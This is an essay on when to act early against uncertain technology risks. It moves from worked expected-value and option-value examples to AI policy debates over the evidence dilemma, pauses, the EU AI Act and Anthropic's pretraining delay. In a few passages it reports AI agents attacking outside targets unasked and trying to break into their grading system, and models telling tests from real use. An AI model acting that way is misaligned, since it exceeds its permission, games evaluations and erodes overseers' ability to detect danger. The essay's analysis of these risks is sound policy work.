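Here *p* is the chance that the technology arrives within five years, *L* is the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, *r* is the share of that loss the precaution would avert, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion and a $1 billion precaution would avert 40% of it. Acting is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1 / (0.4 × 10), or 25%. Before the milestone, *p* was 0.19, so the precaution would have saved 0.19 × 0.4 × 10, or about $0.75 billion on average, less than it costs. Afterwards it saves about $1.4 billion on average, so she should act.

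The surprise changed her decision only because the threshold of 25% lies between 19% and 35%. If the loss were $100 billion, the threshold would be 2.5%, and she should have acted before the milestone. Isidor Rabi reasoned this way about Enrico Fermi's ten per cent, without needing a past surprise. If the precaution cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and she should not act even now. An action as costly and irreversible as the invasion of Iraq needs a much higher probability than a modest precaution does. She learns nothing about *r*, *L* or *C* from the early milestone, and people often disagree about those by more than a factor of two, which is about how much the milestone raised *p*.

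### One early milestone out of ten

Now suppose the planner heard about the milestone from an advocate of early action, who had looked through ten milestones and told her about one that came early. The ten are independent, and each had the same odds as before. The advocate would have had an example to give if any of them had come early, so the planner has learned only that at least one did.

That was likely under both theories, with a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65% if progress is slow and 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 99.9% if it is fast. Multiplying by her original confidence in each theory gives 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 for slow and 0.2 × 0.999 = 0.20 for fast. The probability of fast progress rises only to 0.20 / 0.72, or 28%, and the chance of arrival within five years only to 22%. The precaution would now save about $0.9 billion and cost $1 billion, so she should not act. With these numbers,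 the decision changes back to not acting once the advocate has searched through seven or more milestones.

She can do better by asking about the other nine. If she learns exactly how many of the ten came early, she can use the full record.

| Milestones that came early | Probability of fast progress | Arrival within five years | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.6% | 10% | No |
| 2 of 10 | 5% | 12% | No |
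| 3 of 10 | 34% | 25.2% | Yes, barely |
| 4 of 10 | 82% | 47% | Yes |

One early milestone out of ten is strong evidence for slow progress, because fast progress should have produced about five. Hearing only the advocate's story made her slightly more confident in fast progress, which the full record nearly rules out.

Real milestones are rarely independent. If all ten depended on the same breakthrough and always came early or late together, the advocate's search would have made no difference, and the probability of fast progress would be 56% again. All ten would also provide no more evidence than one. Better language models, for example, raised several AI test scores at once. A list of related surprises therefore deserves less weight than its length suggests, but an advocate also gains less by choosing among them.

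### Wider at both ends

With only two theories, the early milestone could only bring the planner's forecast forward. But Yudkowsky took Deep Blue's chess victory to mean that chess had been easier than people thought, and her milestone may have been easier too.

Suppose she splits the 20% she gave to fast progress, keeping 10% on it and putting 10% on a third theory, in which the milestone is easier than it looks and the dangerous technology has only a 0.5% chance of arriving each year. The milestone had a 50% chance of coming early under this theory too. If the milestone does come early, the probabilities become 44% for slow progress, 28% for fast progress and 28% for the third theory. The chance that the technology arrives within five years rises from 13% to 20%, which is still too low for her to act. The chance that it is still absent after a century also rises, from 17% to 23%.

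Under the earlier bell-shaped forecast, centred thirty years from now, a wider spread can be a reason to begin a precaution that takes twenty years. The table adds a shorter and a longer lead time, and again gives the chance that the technology arrives before a precaution started today is ready.

| Lead time | Standard deviation 5 years | Standard deviation 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | practically zero | 0.6% |
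| 20 years | 2% | 16% |
| 35 years | 84% | 69% |

If a precaution takes five years, the wider forecast hardly changes the risk of being too late, and the planner can wait. If it takes twenty, the wider forecast multiplies that risk by about seven, which is why people who use Mosca's rule to protect long-lived secrets from quantum computers have to consider the early end of the forecast. If it takes thirty-five, the wider forecast lowers the risk, because it adds some chance that the technology will arrive late.

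A wider spread of possible delays also favours acting early when each year of delay does more damage than the last. Suppose the damage, in units, is the square of the delay in years. If protection is certain to be five years late, the damage is 25 units. If it is equally likely to be on time or ten years late, the average delay is still five years, but the average damage is (0 + 100) / 2, or 50 units. If every year of delay did the same damage, the average damage would be the same in both cases.

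Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that pollution may do barely noticeable damage until it passes an unknown tipping point and the damage becomes severe. This possibility favours earlier and stronger action, but he asks how far countries should go, and whether they should cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1930 levels. The cost of cutting pollution also rises steeply, from very little for the first reductions to an extreme amount for the last. These points make a good case for starting with the cheap reductions, and a weaker case for making all of them at once.

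### Uncertain, so safe; uncertain, so urgent

People who don't know when a danger will arrive often conclude that they can carry on as usual. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" on Astral Codex Ten. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares it to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and does nothing, because the experts also think it may well not erupt. Our planner would make the same mistake if she adopted the slow theory outright because it was more likely before the milestone. That would cut her estimate of the five-year risk from 19% to 9.6% without any evidence.

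Ord also criticises officials who put off a decision until the uncertainty clears. He thinks the date of transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically changes civilisation, will probably stay uncertain until it is upon us, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

The opposite fallacy is to argue that we must act now because nobody can rule out an early arrival. Uncertainty doesn't always make an early arrival more likely. If the planner had been sure of fast progress, her five-year risk would have been 55.6%, and any doubt would have lowered it. She also can't use the argument to choose a precaution, because the mere possibility of an early arrival supports spending $1 billion and $100 billion equally well. She needs to estimate *p*, even roughly, and compare it with the cost.

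Each fallacy treats one answer as correct until somebody disproves it. One of Alexander's readers called this "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes the risk is zero and the other assumes the technology is dangerous. American analysts made a similar mistake when they asked for proof that Iraq had no weapons.

### What waiting is worth

So far the planner has compared acting now with never acting, but she could also wait and decide later. Economists have worked out how to value the option to wait when some decisions can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that an activity should generally be restricted somewhat when its environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He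 showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the reasoning with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing it can't be undone, but a government that keeps it can still clear it later. In the example, clearing later is worth 140 whether or not the forest turns out to be valuable, while keeping it is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. A government that waits to find out gets 320 or 140, while one that has promised to keep the forest forever gets 320 or 60. The gain from being able to learn before committing is called *quasi-option value*.

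Suppose our planner can wait for a study that will establish within a year whether progress is slow or fast. She will then pay for the precaution only if progress is fast and the technology has not already arrived. If progress is fast, the chance of arrival in years two to five is 55.6% − 15% = 40.6%, so the precaution saves an expected 0.406 × $4 billion, or $1.63 billion. She has an 85% chance of still needing it after the first year, so its expected cost is $0.85 billion. The difference is $0.78 billion. Given the early milestone, the chance of fast progress is 56%, and multiplying by this gives waiting an expected value of $0.43 billion.

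The table compares the options at each probability of fast progress. In the last row, she acts now but can recover 80% of the cost if the study finds that progress is slow.

| Average net benefit, $ billion | Before the milestone (20%) | One picked from ten (28%) | One milestone, not picked (56%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, cost not recoverable | −0.25 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Wait a year for the study | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
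| Act now, 80% recoverable | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

If she can't recover the cost, waiting for the study is always better, though only slightly in the last column. If she can recover most of it, even a picked milestone, which is weak evidence, justifies starting at once. It therefore takes a much less impressive surprise to justify a *reversible measure* than to justify one whose cost she can't recover.

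Waiting is valuable here only because the study will settle the question. Without the study, a year in which nothing happened would lower the probability of fast progress only from 56% to 52%. Waiting a year before acting would then be worth $0.13 billion, compared with $0.41 billion for acting now. As the OECD puts it, if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

Irreversibility can therefore favor either waiting or acting. Pindyck points out that money sunk into a policy is a reason to wait, while permanent damage is a reason to act, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects. The economist Charles Sims reports that the effect of sunk costs is often larger in environmental policy. He has re-examined that result for cases where damage becomes irreversible after a tipping point, which are closer to the disasters that advocates of early action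 fear.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expecting to learn more about a danger should make us more careful in the meantime only under restrictive conditions. In their model, people consume a product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed in total. Expecting better information gives them a reason to wait before cutting back ("learn then act"), since they may find that they never needed to. But they may also learn that they must cut back sharply, which is a reason to consume less now ("act then learn").

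Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Expecting better information later justifies more caution now only if *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. In a common formula, where γ sets the level of risk aversion and *c* is consumption, prudence is (γ + 1) / *c* and risk aversion is γ / *c*. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ must be less than 1. Economists often assume that γ is higher than 1, in which case expecting better information is a reason to take less precaution today.

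Economists have seldom measured the value of waiting, and their results differ. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered less than estimating the forest's ordinary values accurately. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what they would pay for the cleanup.

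### Control declines while knowledge grows

The planner's calculation assumed that the precaution would work as well next year as it does now. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that this assumption is usually false. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control is lost because people and institutions have by then adjusted to the technology and have an interest in keeping it.

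For the planner, waiting improves knowledge of *p* and *L* but reduces *r*. Suppose a year's delay means the precaution would avert only 30% of the loss instead of 40%. Waiting for the study would then be worth $0.20 billion after the early milestone, less than half the value of acting at once. Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to favour decisions that people can correct later, which is sensible when keeping a choice open costs little.

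His dilemma does not always fully hold. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments kept enough control to adjust the rules later, but OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 once it was released. Before using the dilemma to justify early action, a planner should ask what would make later control harder in her own case.

### Which work to begin first

Acting early can mean several kinds of work, and a surprise affects them differently. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people trying to prevent a catastrophe for all humanity should do each kind of work. Research on a specific danger is usually better done later, because people are "nearsighted" about the future. A researcher who starts decades ahead may work on the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or on something that others would have done anyway with better tools.

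Other work does more good when it starts early, including correcting a mistaken course, training people and building an organisation's skills. Recruiting others can do the most good, because the recruits go on to recruit more. Ord thought an hour spent on recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later, but warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse. He was least sure about research that has to proceed in stages, each depending on the last. The need for stages is a reason to start early, but he did not know how many years such research takes.

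Ord suggested that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. The figures were his own judgements. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or gives a new field credibility. When he wrote, experts surveyed about human-level AI gave a median date of 2040, which left about 25 years.

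By 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. His argument implies that specific research has become more valuable since 2014, because less time remains for slower investments to pay off. But the long end of the range is still a reason to keep making slower investments. He recalls hesitating to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and he is glad he went ahead. This is only one case, which Ord chose from his own experience and which turned out well, but it shows how someone who plans only for an early date can miss useful work.

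### What a false alarm costs later

If our planner acts on a 35% risk, there is a 65% chance that nothing will arrive within five years, and people may say she raised a false alarm. If they then ignore her next warning, the rule left out part of the cost of acting. After the early milestone, acting was worth $0.41 billion on average, so the loss of trust would have to cost more than $0.63 billion (0.41 / 0.65) to reverse the decision.

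Tornado warnings in the United States provide some of the best evidence on how much false alarms reduce trust, because about three-quarters of them are false. Older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found that false alarms did not make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found the opposite. They compared tornadoes from 1986 onwards in places with different shares of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Deaths and injuries are the outcomes that matter most, but the comparison can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

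Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. People took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. By their estimate, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower when the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher. But people did not know how often their local warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most counties had a rate above 50%. An error rate that people don't notice seems unlikely to make them complacent, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urged caution about the result.

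Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter or other action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. On average, 87% of a county's warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning was false. Complacency may therefore have already set in nearly everywhere, leaving little difference between counties to detect. The survey is still a serious challenge to the idea that false alarms reliably destroy trust.

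Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. Our planner therefore can't protect her reputation by keeping quiet.

Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, though probably only a modest amount. But the studies are an imperfect guide to warnings about new technology, because sheltering from a tornado takes minutes and forecasters soon get another chance to prove themselves. A planner who persuades a government to spend $1 billion may wait decades for another chance.

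She can reduce the harm from a false alarm by the way she gives the warning. University of Washington psychologists tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions, and found that warnings worked best when they included a probability (Society for Risk Analysis, *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*). The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) thinks that repeated false alarms weaken people's response over time, but that agencies help maintain trust by being open.

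Ord thinks naming a single year is particularly risky. Forecasters may mean that the event has an even chance of happening by then, but most people think they can start complaining if it hasn't happened by that year. He expects this to hurt the reputation of *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which many journalists reported as a prediction. Our planner would do better to publish both the 35% chance of arrival and her 25% threshold for acting. Anyone could then see that she didn't expect an arrival within the five years, and why she still thought the precaution was worth taking.

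## How AI policy uses the argument

Legislators who write rules for AI rarely have numbers as definite as the planner's 35% chance of arrival and 25% threshold for acting. The technology changes quickly, there is little data on the harm it does, and their advisers disagree about what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prepared for governments by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this situation the "evidence dilemma", a term policymakers have since adopted.

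### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes or unable to prevent it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report linked this dilemma to "rapid and unexpected advancements" in AI and warned of sudden leaps in what AI can do. It used the argument from past surprise cautiously, to show that both choices are risky, without concluding that governments should act now.

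A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave a different reason for the dilemma, which is that AI's abilities change quickly while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects on society. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone being surprised. Even if forecasters predicted every new model correctly, proof of harm could still come after the harm. The report adds that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years.

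The dilemma is hardest for measures that are expensive or difficult to undo. By contrast, if a government makes companies report accidents and then receives few reports, it has lost very little by acting early.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) handles the dilemma by separating risks to address now from risks that can wait. Its researchers argue that waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms is too dangerous. But they defer work on risks that would require abilities not yet in sight, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. This agrees with Toby Ord's view that research on a specific danger is usually better done late. The weak point is judging which abilities are in sight. Some have arrived before forecasters saw them coming, which is a good reason to look further ahead when deciding what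 to defer.

### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published the same year by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers, argued that governments should require strong evidence of the risks behind any "highly committal policy". It also called for more research on *marginal risk*, which is how much AI adds to an existing danger. This is reasonable, because a program that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if any library has the same instructions.

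Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies know the most about their systems and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published an account of what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Under these conditions, failing to find a harm is weak evidence that there is none, as it was when the early U-2 flights found no missiles.

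Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registering large models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

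Their historical examples are less convincing. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics around 1965, but the US Surgeon General had already reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies were denying strong evidence, which is different from having little. People also remember the warnings about tobacco and climate change because they were sound. The argument for process rules doesn't need these examples, since a rule that produces information is most useful when information is scarce.

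Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen authors had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. This criticism is fair, but it does not address the article's argument. The two sides are closer than the tone suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted a model registry and incident reporting, but did not say what role regulators should have. In 2025 they and three others argued in *Science* that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether governments should compel companies to provide evidence.

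In California the two sides largely compromised. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the evidence dilemma to describe the problem. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents.

Anthropic supported the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know how the danger would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because the company's Claude Mythos Preview was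 so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. He now wants rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and a government power to block unsafe models.

Amodei argues from a trend rather than from past surprises. He says that AI's abilities had grown predictably with computing power for over a decade, so he and his colleagues could see where it was heading, but other people were slow to believe it. The trend is better evidence about the next few years than a list of failed forecasts, though he has a commercial interest in persuading people that his product is powerful.

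### Resilience, and the objection that it will be too slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building tools to detect AI-generated content. A major advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require knowing when a dangerous model will arrive or who will make it. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether or not the attacker used AI.

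Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures based on fears of superhuman AI, such as restricting advanced models to a few trusted companies. They argue that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, such measures will do harm by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on a few systems. Bengio and colleagues write that a fault in one widely used model can already spread to every product built on it. But they also note that, as with GPT-2, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

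The AI Futures Project objects that resilience takes time to build. Its researchers expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with each model helping to build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that cautious institutions will adopt AI slowly. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that AI companies can use their own models immediately, with little regulation to slow them. It adds that the scenario doesn't require a sudden jump, because continuous progress can still be too fast to manage.

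Much therefore depends on whether an AI system can do serious harm before many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from putting it to use. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, carried out cyberattacks on outside targets without being asked. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Even so, the incident counts against the idea that institutions such as hospitals and courts will slow AI enough to keep it safe, because the agents did harm without going through any of them.

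There is also some evidence that the loop has started. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually, and a doubling in speed is still compatible with that. But it means anyone building defences has less time than they would have expected in 2025.

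### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise made in advance to take a stated protective step once a stated capability is observed. It addresses the evidence dilemma by settling the response early and leaving the most demanding part until there is evidence. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, several of which contain such promises. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They acted without proof that the danger was real and could keep releasing models.

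Most of these promises are voluntary, and a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. The promises also depend on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. There is little evidence so far on how well the frameworks reduce risk.

A less obvious problem is that faster progress can leave too little time to put protections in place. Suppose a company promises to protect its models against foreign spies once a test shows they have a certain ability. The protection takes eighteen months to put in place, and the company expects the real danger two years after the test result, which leaves six months to spare. If progress then doubles in speed, the danger comes after one year, six months before the protection is ready.

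Past surprises are relevant to the commitment even though it names no date. If AI has often moved faster than forecasters expected, a company should choose an earlier trigger or start the slowest part of the work before the trigger is reached. It has much less reason to change its plans for measures that take only days, such as closing the accounts of suspicious users.

### The case for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised an open letter to ask AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not stop. Since then some campaigners have asked for much longer pauses.

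Yudkowsky and Soares warn in If Anyone Builds It that there may be no clear sign of dangerous AI until it is too late for an international agreement. Their argument depends mainly on their belief that such AI would be lethal, and past surprises show only that we can't be sure it is decades away.

The mathematician Olle Häggström supports a complete stop with a metaphor that he repeats in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A driver in thick fog knows that the Grand Canyon is nearby but not where the edge is. Häggström says that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough and that the driver must stop the car.

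Whether Häggström is right depends on how far the driver can see. A car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour and 28 metres from 50. Slowing to 50 lets her stop in time if she can see 40 metres ahead, but not if she can see only her hand. In AI, the distance she can see corresponds to how well tests detect danger, and the stopping distance corresponds to the time it takes to respond. Häggström's conclusion follows if the tests are nearly useless, but a slower pace could be enough if they give some warning. The metaphor also depends on the canyon being near, which people like Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

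In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks learning how to make superhuman AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

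Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree about how hard safety is and how China would behave. Counting how often AI progress came sooner than forecast cannot settle either question.

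Some people dismiss these proposals by pointing to a past false alarm. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), objected that these were the people who had worried about GPT-2, and that a pause would suit a company already taking in billions of dollars. GPT-2 was only one alarm, and the misuse that OpenAI feared did appear with later models. Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to examine the proposal closely. Scientific American reported similar suspicions, including a computer scientist's remark that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

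In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, such as ways to verify that others are slowing down too, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The employees argued that society "may need the option to buy time", and that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. This uncertainty is enough to justify their request, because developing the tools is a smaller commitment than using them and would take years to do well.

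### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before most governments were considering such a law. It sorted AI systems by use, proposing to ban a few uses and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different purposes.

EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success made those systems a central issue. The final agreement on the AI Act, reached in December 2023, included duties for developers of general-purpose models and stricter duties for developers of the most powerful ones. The Act presumes a model is in the stricter group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August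 2025.

The Act's history supports both halves of the evidence dilemma. The Commission started early and so designed the law around the wrong kind of system. But a bill was already moving through the legislature, so lawmakers could add rules for general-purpose models within thirteen months of ChatGPT's release. Starting from nothing would probably have taken them much longer. An early law can therefore be useful as something to amend, even when its first version misses the main development.

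ChatGPT surprised many legislators and showed them which systems to regulate, but not how dangerous those systems were. The threshold they chose, which is based on the computing power used in training, shows how quickly a specific rule can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now improve models partly by letting them use more computing power while answering, which the threshold does not count. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law.

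The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, the same month that BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio's work, gives for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The amendment took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, about seven years after the law was first proposed.

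AI can change greatly in one year, so a seven-year lead time is a good reason to start work on laws early. It is also a reason to include only what lawmakers can specify well, because companies can't follow standards that nobody has written, and the EU needed eight months just to change the date.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if the safety work was not good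 enough by January.

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. He wrote in September 2026 that studying the safety of the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, and because of the attacks by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. That fear is a forecast, but the two observations behind it are direct evidence about current systems.

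Lifland calculated that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, because the company's research continues while pretraining is delayed. That is less than a tenth of the delay's length, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much such a wait would delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

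| Measure | Estimated postponement | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superhuman AI (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superhuman AI (Gould and Bostock) |
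| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI able to do nearly all office work (Lifland) |

The waits achieve more than the delay because they apply to each new AI model and slow the loop. But Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of one year. These figures all come from a single model whose builders expect AI to speed up its own development. If the loop is weaker than they assume, the waits will matter less but will also be less necessary.

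The stated purpose of the six-week delay was to improve security and alignment before Anthropic trained a more powerful model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from developing new models to safety work. If they prevent a theft or find a serious flaw, the delay will have been worthwhile even though it barely changed the date. In the planner's terms, the company was trying to raise *r*, the share of the loss that its precautions would avert.

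Outsiders cannot easily check this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and they should be able to check. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much, although other news may have contributed.

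Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation Amodei proposes but thinks he puts too much faith in careful management. Anthropic's delay is still a good example of a reversible measure, because the company can end it at any time. If the danger proves small, Anthropic will have lost a few weeks and gained better security.

### Sorting the measures

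The main proposals differ greatly in how much would be lost by adopting them if there were no danger. The ratings below are rough judgements, based partly on how long similar measures have taken.

| Measure | Lead time | Can people undo it? | Cost if there is no danger | Depends on an early arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting duties | One to several years for a law | Easily | Low | Hardly |
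| Incident reporting | Months to set up, years to build a useful record | Easily | Low | Hardly |
| Security against theft | Months for basic steps, years to stop a foreign state | Yes, but nobody can undo a theft | Low to moderate | Somewhat |
| Licensing | Years, to build an agency and agree on tests | With difficulty | Moderate to high | Somewhat |
| Limits on computing power | Months to years, mostly for ways to check | Yes, but lost research stays lost | High | Strongly |
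| Pause | Weeks for one company, years for a verified treaty | Yes, but lost benefits stay lost | Very high | Strongly |

A past surprise can't justify any of these measures by itself, because there must also be a reason to think the coming ability is dangerous. Where that danger is plausible, the surprise is enough to support testing, reporting and basic security without proof that today's models do serious harm. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If reporting cost a developer a hypothetical $5 million on a $500 million model, it would add 1%. Even a small chance that the danger will arrive early could justify that expense, and the reports would still be useful if it arrived late.

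Early action is slightly harder to justify for security. Protecting a model from ordinary criminals makes commercial sense regardless of future risks. Protecting it from a determined foreign government is expensive, and the argument for starting now is that the work takes years and a stolen model can't be recovered. The loss happens before anyone sees the damage, as when spies copy encrypted messages now to decrypt later.

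Licensing needs more direct evidence than past surprises. An agency that can forbid a model must have tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, or it will block useful products and approve harmful ones. Lifland admits that contested judgements are unavoidable with today's science, although he prefers them to leaving the decision to companies. Past surprises are a good reason to hire the agency's experts and develop the tests early, but blocking a model requires evidence that it can do a particular kind of harm. Such evidence now exists for cyberattacks, in the results for Mythos Preview.

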